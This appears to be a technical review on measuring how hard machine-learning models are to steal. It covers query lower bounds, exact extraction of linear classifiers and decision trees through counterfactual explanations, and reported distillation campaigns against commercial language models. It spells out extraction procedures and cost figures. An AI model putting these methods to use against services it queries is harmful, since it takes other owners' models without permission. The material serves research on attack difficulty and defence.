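Input size, the number of values in one input, works well as a denominator for linear models but poorly for image networks. Liu and colleagues resized all their images to 32 by 32 pixels, and fidelity still varied widely. An owner could also replace every pixel with a two-by-two block of identical pixels, which would quadruple the input size without adding any information.

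Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, tested how image size affects ordinary training. They resized computer-generated pictures of two dog breeds to between 16 and 256 pixels a side and found that size made little difference to how many examples a network needed to tell the breeds apart. Image size may matter more to an attacker who has to generate images from scratch. Oliynyk and colleagues tallied data-free attacks, mostly on low-resolution images, and leave open whether such attacks would work on high-resolution ones.

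Intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to describe the data. Photographs of a cup on a turntable under a dimmable lamp may have thousands of pixels each, but their intrinsic dimension is 2, because the cup's angle and the lamp's brightness determine the whole picture.

Real collections come with no such list of variables, so Pope and colleagues estimate the dimension from distances between images. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the number of points within distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^d$. When $d$ is large, most of an image's neighbours therefore lie at nearly the same distance. If $T_j(x)$ is the distance from image $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at $x$ is

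$$\hat m_k(x)=\left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_j(x)}\right]^{-1}.$$

With $k=3$, neighbours at distances 8, 9 and 10 give an estimate of 6.1, while neighbours at 9, 9.5 and 10 give 12.8. To get one figure for a dataset, the researchers take the harmonic mean of these local estimates.

| Dataset | Numbers per image | Intrinsic dimension, $k=3$ | Intrinsic dimension, $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
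| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 13 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 11 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 43 |

In ordinary training, networks tend to need more data when the data's intrinsic dimension is higher. When Pope and colleagues generated images with 16, 32, 64 or 128 dimensions of variation, networks needed more images to reach the same test error as the dimension increased. The difficulty of telling apart pairs of classes from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also broadly rose with the datasets' estimated dimensions. There were exceptions when there were few training examples, and SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer in difficulty than their dimensions suggested. Pope and colleagues conclude that intrinsic dimension is one of several influences on difficulty.

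Intrinsic dimension fails as a measure of stealing difficulty on CIFAR-100, which has a slightly lower intrinsic dimension than CIFAR-10 although Jindal and colleagues found its classifier much harder to copy. The estimate uses only the images, not their labels. Liu and colleagues built their CelebA task from three attributes (heavy makeup, a slightly open mouth and a smile). A task that used the same photographs to identify individuals would have the same intrinsic dimension but would presumably be much harder.

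The figure also depends on the estimator. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) uses a method based on image-generating models and estimates MNIST's dimension at 97, or about 30 after shrinking the images to 12 by 12 pixels. An attack that makes 60,000 queries to an MNIST classifier would use about 4,600 queries per dimension under Pope and colleagues' highest estimate and about 620 under the estimate of 97.

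Dividing the query count by the task's intrinsic dimension may be the wrong correction. In learning theory, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with intrinsic dimension, so a task with twice the dimension could take far more than twice the queries.

### The learning curve

A learning curve measures the need for data directly. The owner trains the same network design on larger and larger sets of labelled examples and records the test error each time. Over a wide range, the error $E$ often follows a power law in the number of examples $n$:

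$$E(n)=c\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

The constant $c$ sets the height of the curve, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls. Halving the error takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many examples.

In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) link such exponents to intrinsic dimension. They start with a smooth function on a $d$-dimensional unit cube. Dividing the cube into smaller cubes with sides of length $s$ and approximating the function by a linear piece in each takes $N=s^{-d}$ pieces. The error of each piece is proportional to $s^2$, so the squared error is proportional to $s^4$, which equals $N^{-4/d}$. They propose that a ReLU network does something similar, with the number of parameters in place of $N$ and the intrinsic dimension of the data in place of $d$, so the exponent is about $4/d$.

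This exponent describes how error falls as the network grows, with unlimited data. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) also traces the exponent for the amount of data to intrinsic dimension. If the same $4/d$ applies to an attacker's queries, a task with intrinsic dimension 8 would have an exponent of 0.5, and halving the error would take $2^2=4$ times as many queries. With dimension 16, the exponent would be 0.25, and halving the error would take $2^4=16$ times as many.

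Sharma and Kaplan tested their theory in a way that resembles model stealing. They gave "teacher" networks random parameters and between 2 and 19 input features, then trained "student" networks on the teachers' answers. The exponents matched $4/d$ closely. But Sharma and Kaplan varied the student's size, not the number of answers it learned from, so the experiment doesn't show how many queries it takes to copy a model.

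For language models, the formula gives only a limit. The exponent measured for GPT-type models implies a dimension of about 53, while Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. Halving the error would take about 9,700 times as many parameters at a dimension of 53 and 5.9 million times as many at 90. Anyone using the exponent should therefore measure it on the curve itself.

The data exponent alone does not fully describe a task's difficulty. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* reports that merging classes into broader ones leaves this exponent unchanged, so any change in difficulty must appear in the height of the curve. A more usable measure is the number of labelled examples that a network needs to reach the copy's accuracy. The BERT figures calculated earlier divide the number of queries by this measure.

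Even then, the result depends on which network is used as the substitute. The table uses results from *Attackers Can Do Better* for two substitutes that copied the SimpleNet target with CIFAR-10 images. It gives the share of test images on which each substitute disagreed with the target, and the exponents calculated from those shares.

| Substitute | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries | Exponent, 1,000 to 10,000 | Exponent, 10,000 to 45,000 |
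|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, from scratch | 49.6% | 20.1% | 9.4% | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 18.7% | 10.1% | 8.3% | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Both rows have the same target and task, but above 10,000 queries one curve is four times as steep as the other. The ResNet-18 curve flattens because that copy repeats few of the target's mistakes. The copy's error against the correct labels keeps falling, from 17.8% to 8.0% to 4.7%, with an exponent of about 0.35 throughout. To compare tasks by their learning curves, researchers would have to agree on a reference network and on whether to measure accuracy or fidelity.

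Oliynyk and colleagues propose something close to this test. They suggest training a substitute model on the original data with the correct labels to check whether its design suits the task. The result would be one point on the curve.

### The complexity of the attacker's data

The same researchers also judge how complex the attacker's images are by comparing the copy's score on the attacker's validation set with its score on the CIFAR-10 test set. They conclude that the attacker's images are more complex than CIFAR-10 if the copy scores lower on them, and simpler if it scores higher.

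The table shows fidelity for ResNet-18 substitutes after 45,000 queries.

| Attacker's images | Target | Validation set | CIFAR-10 test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | SimpleNet | 76.02% | 87.83% |
| CINIC-10 | ResNet-34, from scratch | 77.88% | 89.64% |
| CINIC-10 | ResNet-34, pretrained | 83.48% | 91.76% |
| Artificial | SimpleNet | 90.80% | 78.78% |
| Artificial | ResNet-34, from scratch | 92.94% | 77.28% |
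| Artificial | ResNet-34, pretrained | 97.50% | 74.00% |

By this test, CINIC-10 is more complex than CIFAR-10 and the artificial images are simpler. However, the size of the gap depends on the number of queries. For the SimpleNet target, the gap grew from 2.5 points after 1,000 queries to 11.8 after 45,000 with CINIC-10, and shrank from 22.8 to 12.0 over the same range with artificial images.

The gap also reflects differences between the training and test images, not just their complexity. A copy trained on artificial images would probably lose some fidelity on real photographs even if both sets were equally complex. Training and testing each copy on images from the same source gives a cleaner comparison. After 1,000 queries to the SimpleNet target, a ResNet-18 substitute was 93% accurate on artificial images, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on CINIC-10. The order is the same, although the target's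 labelling errors may explain part of the low score on CINIC-10.

Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that attackers do better with complex data than simple data. But CINIC-10 also consists of real photographs, which could explain its advantage over the artificial images. And CIFAR-10 itself, which ranks between the two in complexity, produced the best copies.

An attacker without images like the target's can't calculate the gap, because doing so requires the CIFAR-10 test set. An attacker who copied the pretrained ResNet-34 with artificial images would measure 97.5% fidelity on the validation set but couldn't know that the copy agrees with the target on only 74% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

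## The fewest queries any attacker could need

Every measure so far starts from the number of queries that a particular attack used, so an inefficient attack makes its target look hard to steal. Theorists instead look for the fewest queries that even the best possible attack would need. This minimum still depends on what the model returns for each query, what the attacker knows beforehand and how exact the copy must be.

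### Counting bits

The simplest lower bound comes from counting the answers an attacker could receive. If a target returns one of $k$ labels, $q$ queries can produce at most $k^q$ different sequences of answers. Two targets that give the same sequence look identical to the attacker, so $q$ queries can distinguish at most $k^q$ targets, even if the attacker chooses each query in the light of earlier answers. A network with $N$ parameters of $b$ bits each has $2^{Nb}$ possible settings. To identify an arbitrary one, the attacker needs

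$$q \ge \frac{N\,b}{\log_2 k}.$$

A ResNet-34 has about 21 million parameters, or 672 million bits when stored as 32-bit numbers. If the target returns only one of ten class labels, each answer carries at most 3.32 bits, so reading out every parameter would take at least 202 million queries. If it returns ten 32-bit probabilities, each answer can carry up to 320 bits, and the minimum falls to 2.1 million queries.

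A close copy takes far fewer queries than an exact one. Oliynyk and colleagues used 45,000 labels to reach 96.84% fidelity on a pretrained ResNet-34. Those labels carry at most about 150,000 bits, or one bit for every 4,500 bits in the target's parameters.

Parameter settings that behave identically explain very little of this gap. The ReLU network with 784 inputs and 32 hidden units has 25,120 parameters, which hold about 804,000 bits at 32 bits each. Its hidden units can be reordered in about $2^{118}$ ways without changing its outputs, which saves only 118 bits. Rescaling saves roughly one parameter per hidden unit, or about 1,000 bits. Most of the gap exists because the copy only has to give the same label on natural images, so most digits of most parameters don't matter. The attacker also starts with a lot of knowledge from suitable photographs and pretrained parameters.

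Many answers carry much less information than the maximum. For example, the pretrained ResNet-34's labels for artificial images matched the class named in the prompt 96.78% of the time, so each label gave the attacker at most about 0.31 bits of new information on average, less than a tenth of what a label could carry.

The bound is more useful when the attacker wants the parameters themselves. If parameters and answers both have 64 bits, the attacker needs at least one query per parameter. The attack by Jagielski and colleagues on networks with one hidden layer used 12 queries per parameter, and they show that its query count is the lowest possible up to a constant factor. The method Milli and colleagues analysed earlier needed more queries, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of hidden units.

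For some targets, counting bits gives a bound that is much too low. Jagielski and colleagues describe small networks that output zero except inside a tiny box, defined by a narrow range for each of $k$ input values. Such a network needs $3k$ hidden units in its first layer. If each input value has 256 levels, as in ordinary images, there are $256^k$ possible boxes, or 16.8 million when $k=3$. Identifying the right box takes only 24 bits, but a query that returns zero rules out just one box, so in the worst case the attacker has to try almost all of them. But a copy that always returns zero would match the target on all but one in 16.8 million random inputs.

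### VC dimension and teaching dimension

Learning theory has more refined measures, which describe a class of possible targets, such as all networks with a given design. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible the class is by the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way.

A linear classifier with two inputs draws a straight line across a page and answers "yes" on one side. For three points at the corners of a triangle, some line produces each of the eight possible labellings. No set of four points allows every labelling. At the corners of a square, for example, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that can be labelled in every possible way, so it is 3 for these classifiers and $d+1$ for linear classifiers with $d$ inputs. The number of random labelled examples that guarantees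 a good copy grows in proportion to the VC dimension.

As a measure of how hard one model is to steal, VC dimension has the same weakness as the parameter count, because it depends on the model's design and not on what the model has learned. Roberts and colleagues' four targets, for example, all have the same VC dimension because they share a design.

Teaching dimension is closer to a true minimum. Suppose a teacher knows the target classifier, and a student knows only the class it belongs to. The teacher shows the student labelled inputs until no other classifier in the class fits them. The teaching dimension of the class is the fewest inputs that are enough for the hardest target. For a model that switches from "no" to "yes" at some threshold on a finite scale, the two inputs immediately on either side of the switch are enough.

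Some classes are much harder to teach. Suppose the inputs are 1,000 points in a row and the classifier answers "yes" either on one unbroken stretch of them or nowhere. If the target answers "no" everywhere, the teacher has to show all 1,000 points, because a classifier that answers "yes" only at an omitted point would fit every example shown.

An attacker who wants certainty needs at least as many queries as the teacher, since the answers must rule out the same alternatives. But the attacker doesn't know which inputs to send and may need far more. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) constructs a class of classifiers whose boundaries have four straight pieces. A teacher can always convey the target's labels on any finite set of points with two well-chosen inputs, but the number of queries an attacker needs grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$,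 where $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs on which copy and target may disagree.

Wang and Dughmi suggest that the speed of learning depends on whether a few queries can always rule out half of the remaining candidates. A yes-or-no answer provides a full bit of information only if it splits the candidates evenly. They conjecture that fast learning requires such halving when the class of candidates is infinite, but they give finite classes that can be learned quickly without it. In one version with 10,240 candidates, 20 queries identify the target, not far above the minimum of 14 given by counting bits, but an attacker can need five queries to eliminate the first half. Slow progress early in an attack therefore doesn't prove that the target is hard to steal.

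### Linear classifiers

Theorists understand linear classifiers best. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) connects stealing them to active learning, in which a learner chooses the inputs to have labelled. An active learning method that can invent its own inputs also works as a stealing attack with the same number of queries, so attackers can draw on decades of earlier research.

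An attacker who can choose inputs freely needs far fewer queries than one who sends random inputs. By halving the remaining interval with each query, the attacker can locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001 in ten queries. Random inputs would take on the order of 1,000 queries, because few of them fall close enough to the threshold to be informative. In general, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon$ random labels but only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ chosen ones.

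For a model with $d$ input features, the numbers of chosen and random queries needed both grow roughly in proportion to $d$. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite experiments in which about $2d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ chosen queries were enough. For 100 features and an error of 0.1%, that is about 2,000 queries if the logarithm is to base 2, compared with roughly 100,000 random ones. Choosing queries helps slightly more than this comparison suggests, because those experiments measured error as the distance between the two models' weights. For inputs spread evenly in all directions, a distance of 0.1% means the models disagree on only about 0.03% of inputs.

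No label-only attack can improve much on this. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025) point out in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* that describing a linear classifier to within an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, and that a two-way label supplies at most one bit. The classifier in the example takes about 1,000 bits.

A rare class increases the number of queries an attacker needs. If a model flags one input in 1,000 as fraud, the attacker may need about 1,000 queries to find one. With perfectly reliable labels, the attacker could avoid this search by sending extreme inputs, but Diakonikolas and colleagues argue that even slight noise can make those inputs useless. An attacker who already has a few flagged examples doesn't need the extra queries. Two equally complex fraud detectors can therefore take very different numbers of queries to steal, depending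 on how common fraud is and which examples the attacker already has.

Attackers who must choose their inputs from a fixed pool lose most of the advantage of choosing. Wang and Dughmi explain why with points placed around a curve, such as 1,000 points on a circle. A straight line can cut off any one of them, so a linear classifier may answer "yes" at just one point. An attacker limited to these points may have to try nearly all of them to find it. An attacker who can query anywhere can send inputs far outside the circle, where the "yes" side of the line takes up almost half of all directions. Each answer narrows down the direction of the "yes" point, and the search takes about ten steps.

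With two or more inputs, the pool attacker therefore still needs about $1/\varepsilon$ queries. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a similar result for normally distributed inputs, where choosing from a pool hardly helps unless the pool's size is exponential in $d$. Attackers who query image classifiers with photographs they already have are in a similar position.

These bounds also assume that the service answers truthfully. Chandrasekaran and colleagues stole most of their linear classifiers with about 900 queries, which cost $0.09 at Amazon's prices. When the service randomly changed some of its answers, stealing the same classifiers took about 36,500 queries and cost $3.65.

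### Counterfactual answers

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's answer. A bank that refuses a loan might explain that its model would have approved the same application with an income of $42,000. This gives the customer a nearby input on the other side of the decision boundary, which an attacker who sees only labels has to search for.

Attackers save queries even when they use these explanations imprecisely. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that trained a substitute model on counterfactuals. With 1,000 queries, the substitute reached about 93% fidelity on a census dataset, although the attacker knew only how each feature was distributed on its own. The attack could outperform a conventional one that had eight times as many labels and full knowledge of the data's distribution.

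For a linear classifier, one counterfactual can reveal the whole boundary. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* for explanations that return the nearest point on the boundary by straight-line distance. Suppose the hidden boundary is $3x_1+4x_2=10$ and the attacker queries $(0,0)$. The service returns $(1.2,\,1.6)$. The shortest path to a line meets it at a right angle, so the step from $(0,0)$ to $(1.2,\,1.6)$ gives the direction of the weights, which must be in the ratio 3 to 4. The returned point lies on the boundary, so substituting it gives the constant, $3\times1.2+4\times1.6=10$. The attacker may also need one ordinary label to learn which side is "yes".

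A counterfactual reveals less under other distance measures. If the service minimises the sum of the changes to all features, it can always find a nearest counterfactual that changes only the feature with the largest weight. One such answer leaves the other weights unknown, so Otto and colleagues' method needs $d+1$ queries. Some services return a "robust" counterfactual, which lies slightly beyond the boundary so that small changes don't reverse the decision. The same method then needs $d+1$ robust counterfactuals and $d+1$ ordinary labels.

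The table applies these results to a linear classifier with 100 inputs. The label rows are for an error of 0.1% and omit constant and logarithmic factors where the theory does.

| What the attacker sends and receives | Queries | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs, labels | about 100,000 | approximate |
| Chosen inputs, labels | about 2,000 | approximate |
| Chosen inputs, probabilities | 101 | exact |
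| Chosen inputs, counterfactuals with the smallest sum of changes | 101 | exact |
| One input, counterfactual at the smallest straight-line distance | 1, plus a label | exact |

Stealing the same classifier can take 100,000 queries or only two, so the minimum number of queries depends on what the service returns as well as on the model. An owner who adds explanations to the responses can make the model far easier to steal without changing it.

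### The competitive ratio

Decision trees have more complicated boundaries than linear classifiers, but an attacker can still recover them exactly. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) measures attacks on them with the competitive ratio, which comes from the study of online algorithms. These algorithms make each decision using only the information gathered so far. For example, a robot mapping an unfamiliar house has to search for walls, while one that already has the map only needs to check it. Comparing the distances they travel shows how much farther the first robot goes because it starts without the map.

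For model stealing, let $Q_A(f)$ be the number of queries that attack $A$ needs to copy target $f$ exactly. Let $Q_{\text{opt}}(f)$ be the fewest that an attacker who already knew $f$ would need to confirm it. The competitive ratio is the worst value over all targets in a class:

$$\text{competitive ratio}=\max_f\frac{Q_A(f)}{Q_{\text{opt}}(f)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the attacker needs no extra queries to make up for not knowing the target, while a ratio of 50 means that for at least one target the attack needs 50 times the minimum number of queries.

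Their attack recovers trees that compare one feature at a time with a threshold, which they call a split level. It does this by repeatedly dividing the input space.

1. The attacker takes a region, at first the whole input space, and queries its centre.
2. The service returns the centre's label and the nearest counterfactual inside that region.
3. If there is a counterfactual, the feature that changed reveals a threshold, and the attacker cuts the region in two there.
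4. If there is none, the whole region has one label and is finished.
5. The attacker repeats this until every region is finished.

Suppose a lender's model refuses applicants with incomes up to $30,000. It offers the others a low interest rate if their debts are at most $60,000 and a standard rate otherwise. Both features run from 0 to $100,000. The first query, at $50,000 for each, gets the low rate. The debt threshold is closer to this point than the income threshold is, so the attacker splits the space at a debt of $60,000. The income threshold runs through both parts, so the attacker has to find it twice, which takes two more queries. Confirming the four resulting regions takes another four, for a total of seven.

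Someone who knew the model would need five queries. The first, next to the income threshold, separates everyone with an income up to $30,000 from the rest, and the second confirms that all of them get a refusal. The third finds the debt threshold, and the last two confirm the remaining regions. The ratio for this target is therefore 7/5, or 1.4.

The general formula follows the same logic. If feature $j$ has $s_j$ thresholds, they divide the input space into at most $L=\prod_j(s_j+1)$ regions. Producing $L$ regions takes $L-1$ cuts, and confirming them takes $L$ queries. With $n$ thresholds in total, the attacker who knows the target needs at least $n$ queries for the cuts and $n+1$ for the regions. The sum that Khouna and colleagues give for the competitive ratio simplifies to

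$$\frac{2\prod_{j}(s_j+1)-1}{2n+1}.$$

The table applies this to trees with ten thresholds, for which $2n+1$ is always 21.

| Position of the ten thresholds | Regions | Worst-case queries | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one feature | 11 | 21 | 1 |
| Five on each of two features | 36 | 71 | 3.4 |
| Two on each of five features | 243 | 485 | 23 |
| One on each of ten features | 1,024 | 2,047 | 97 |

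All four rows have the same number of thresholds, so dividing by that number would not distinguish them. The query count depends on how many features the thresholds involve. Khouna and colleagues give a simpler estimate of the worst case, proportional to the product of the $s_j$. With one threshold on each of ten features, that product is 1, so the estimate makes sense only if the number of features stays fixed.

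They prove that no attack of this divide-and-repeat type can achieve a better ratio, whichever point it queries in each region. They leave open whether an attack that explores in some other way could do better.

The ratio of 97 comes from a tree designed to make the attack waste queries. The tree tests ten features in turn and stops at the first failure, so it has only 11 end points. The attack happens to find the thresholds in reverse order and cuts the space into 1,024 regions, most of them unnecessary. If neighbouring regions had different labels, like the squares of a chessboard, even an attacker who already knew the tree would have to check all 1,024. The attack would still make 2,047 queries, so the ratio for that tree would be at most 2. A high competitive ratio therefore shows that an attack can waste queries on some tree in the class, not that a particular tree is hard to steal.

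### Trees and forests in experiments

Khouna and colleagues tested the attack on single trees and on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. The forests used COMPAS, a five-feature dataset about criminal defendants. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Trees in the forest | Nodes | Queries for an exact copy | Queries per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 | 0.15 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 | 0.030 |
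| 50 | 9,151 | 148 | 0.016 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 | 0.019 |

Two older attacks, which train a substitute model on counterfactuals, reached 98% to 100% fidelity on test data with 3,000 queries, but neither guaranteed an exact copy.

The number of queries grew in proportion to the number of nodes to the power of 0.38, so doubling the nodes added only about 30% to the queries. Khouna and colleagues explain that the trees in a large forest overlap so much that a single, much smaller tree can reproduce their combined decision. The exact attack's query count reflects that smaller tree. Measured by queries per node, the large forests look about nine times easier to steal than the small one, although most of them took more queries in total.

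COMPAS is a favourable case because three of its five features have only two values, so each can hold only one threshold, which limits the number of regions. For one threshold on each of 40 features, the formula allows 2.2 trillion queries. On single trees, the attack usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' exact method, but this advantage shrank for large trees on the datasets with the most features. The older method also relies on a code that identifies the end point each input reaches, whereas the new one relies on counterfactuals.

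The experiments report how many queries the attack used, without giving the minimum needed for each tree. They show that the attack works well on these datasets, but not how close it came to that minimum.

The attack also depends on an unusually helpful service, one that returns the nearest counterfactual every time and lets the customer restrict the search to a chosen region. Khouna and colleagues count the label and the counterfactual together as one query, so counting them separately would double the total. Finding the nearest counterfactual is a hard optimisation problem, but solvers are improving. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles (2026)* compares several exact methods for random forests and boosted trees. These methods can restrict explanations to plausible changes that a customer could make. A bank that used this restriction, for instance to exclude suggestions that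 a customer become younger, would withhold some of the boundary points the attack needs.

The two older attacks usually did better with approximate counterfactuals than with the nearest ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied. The nearest counterfactual helps more only if the attacker also uses the fact that no closer one exists.

### Deep networks

Image classifiers have no comparable figure. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026), a survey of optimisation methods, describes competitive ratios for tree-based models and query bounds for linear ones. Otto and colleagues note that many other types of model still lack bounds on the number of queries needed for a complete copy.

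For neural networks, proofs mostly cover shallow designs. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) gives an efficient method for extracting networks of depth two and many of depth three, under mild assumptions about the weights. Such results put an upper limit on the queries needed but don't establish a minimum. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent and similar training methods need a number of examples exponential in depth to copy deep networks with random weights. But networks trained on real tasks are far from random, as the success of ordinary substitute models shows.

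Extending the competitive ratio to deep networks is also hard in principle. For an exact copy, even an attacker who already knows the target would have to rule out every other network of the same design. If the design has about nine spare hidden units, those alternatives include networks that match the target everywhere except in a tiny box of inputs. Ruling out all such boxes takes about 16.8 million queries, and with 27 spare units it takes about $5\times10^{21}$. The minimum is then so large that an attack could have a ratio close to 1 and still be impractical.

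Computing the minimum can be intractable too. Jagielski and colleagues prove that checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even with full access to their parameters, so no known method is fast in every case. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes (2026)* proves that, for a special type of query used in fairness audits, finding a small set of queries that identifies the model is NP-complete.

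Allowing approximate copies creates the opposite problem, because confirming one takes too few queries. Someone who already has a perfect copy can send 299 random natural images and, if all the answers match, conclude with 95% confidence that the two models agree on at least 99% of such images. The number is the same for a digit classifier and a classifier of 200 bird species, so dividing raw query counts by it would not change the ranking of targets.

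## Measuring the theft of large language models

A classifier's answers are all the same size, so each query yields an answer of roughly equal value. A large language model answers with text, which can be anywhere from one word to many pages long. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. The customer usually sees only the tokens it picked.

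GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so a one-token answer carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits and a 2,000-token answer at most about 33,000 bits. Each takes one query. Most text is fairly predictable, so real answers carry far less information than these limits, but an attacker will still usually learn much more from the longer answer.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, report both the tokens and the queries an attack uses. Most services charge by the token, so the number of tokens sets the price of an attack. Most also cap the queries a customer can send in a given time, so the number of queries sets how long the attack takes. In one version of their attack, recovering a single number from the model takes $1/(4m)$ queries and $(1+m)/(4m)$ tokens, where $m$ is the number of useful tokens in each answer. Raising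 $m$ from 1 to 9 cuts the queries to a ninth but the tokens only from 0.5 to 0.28. The price therefore falls to a little over half, a much smaller saving than the drop in queries would suggest (ignoring the extra tokens that some services add to each query).

### Missing denominators

As with other commercial models, outsiders rarely know how big a commercial large language model is, so they usually cannot divide the query count by its size. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and how it built the dataset from its technical report, as Carlini and colleagues note. Google did not disclose similar details of PaLM 2.

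The owner has these numbers but would still have to decide what counts as a training example. Developers first train a language model to predict each next token in a huge body of text, so a document of 1,000 tokens could count as one example or as 1,000. They then train it further on much smaller collections of conversations and solved problems. An attacker may want only the abilities that come from this later training, and the size of the original text collection is a poor guide to how hard those abilities are to copy.

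The copy also starts with knowledge from pretraining, as it did in the BERT experiments. In *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), researchers trained a copy built on BERT to imitate commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for use in search. The answers used for training cost about \$88 from OpenAI's model and \$68 from Cohere's. Cohere's model was easier to copy, probably because it was itself a variant of BERT, so shared pretraining seems to help here as it did with image classifiers.

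### Counts published by AI companies

In 2026 several companies accused others of distilling their models, which means training new models on the answers those models gave. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, so the accusations concern permission and scale. Anthropic gave separate figures for three laboratories in February, and its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) added five more counts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described one campaign against Gemini. The daily averages below are the published totals divided by the number of days in each period.

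| Target | Accused | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | DeepSeek | before late February 2026 | over 150,000 | – |
| Claude | Moonshot | before late February 2026 | over 3.4 million | – |
| Claude | MiniMax | before late February 2026 | over 13 million | – |
| Claude | Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Claude | Alibaba | May–July 2026 | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
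| Claude | Moonshot | May–July 2026 | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Claude | Zhipu | 17 days, June–July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Claude | DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Gemini | not named | not stated | over 100,000 prompts | – |

OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a February memo to a US House committee. According to the Taipei Times (2026), the memo described "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around OpenAI's defences.

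The totals depend on the length of the period counted. DeepSeek's July total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. Periods can also overlap. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covers an earlier letter in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. Much of that period falls within the May–July window, so adding this figure to the 151 million would count some exchanges twice.

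Many of these exchanges probably never served as training examples for a copy. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of about three million exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and that Xiaomi had Claude judge the quality of other answers. Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and kept at least some of the replies. On the other hand, SenseTime obtained training data by buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which a count of its own queries would miss.

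None of the published totals includes the number of tokens, the share of answers used in training, or a test of the copy. Anthropic names three versions of Alibaba's Qwen that it says were trained on Claude's answers. Measuring how much they gained would require comparing them with a version trained the same way without those answers, which only Alibaba could make. Google says it detected the campaign against Gemini in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning, so those 100,000 prompts may have yielded little of what the attacker wanted. The counts also depend on each company's judgement of who ran the accounts.

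Converting such a count into tokens per parameter would depend mostly on guesses about model size and answer length. If Claude had between 0.3 and 3 trillion parameters and its answers to Alibaba averaged between 300 and 3,000 tokens, the 151 million exchanges would come to between 0.015 and 1.5 tokens per parameter, a hundredfold range.

### Style, knowledge and reasoning

Even when the number of queries is known exactly, how successful a copy looks depends on the test. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, using between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens. Human raters found the copies competitive with ChatGPT. On standard tests, the copies closed little or none of the gap between the original open models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training answers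 covered well. They had picked up ChatGPT's style without its factual knowledge. An owner who relied on the raters would have concluded that a modest number of queries was enough to steal the model.

Later work has found larger gains, especially when the answers include the target's step-by-step reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its reasoning model R1. A copy with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, while R1 solved 79.8%. The same open model reached only 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its own successes. DeepSeek owned the target and could filter out wrong answers, so an outside attacker might need more queries.

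Anthropic also says that in its own research, distillation gave "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the accused companies had collected. It adds that a distilled model can become more helpful for dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the exchanges barely touch on those subjects. Without figures for the uplift or the number of exchanges, these findings don't give a rate of uplift per exchange, but they suggest that the campaigns made more queries than a useful copy needs.

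These results may be consistent with the 2023 finding. The copy has to learn facts more or less one at a time, but a way of working through problems may carry over to many subjects if the copy already has the relevant knowledge. If so, the number of queries needed to steal a language model would depend heavily on which ability the attacker wants.

### Hidden dimension

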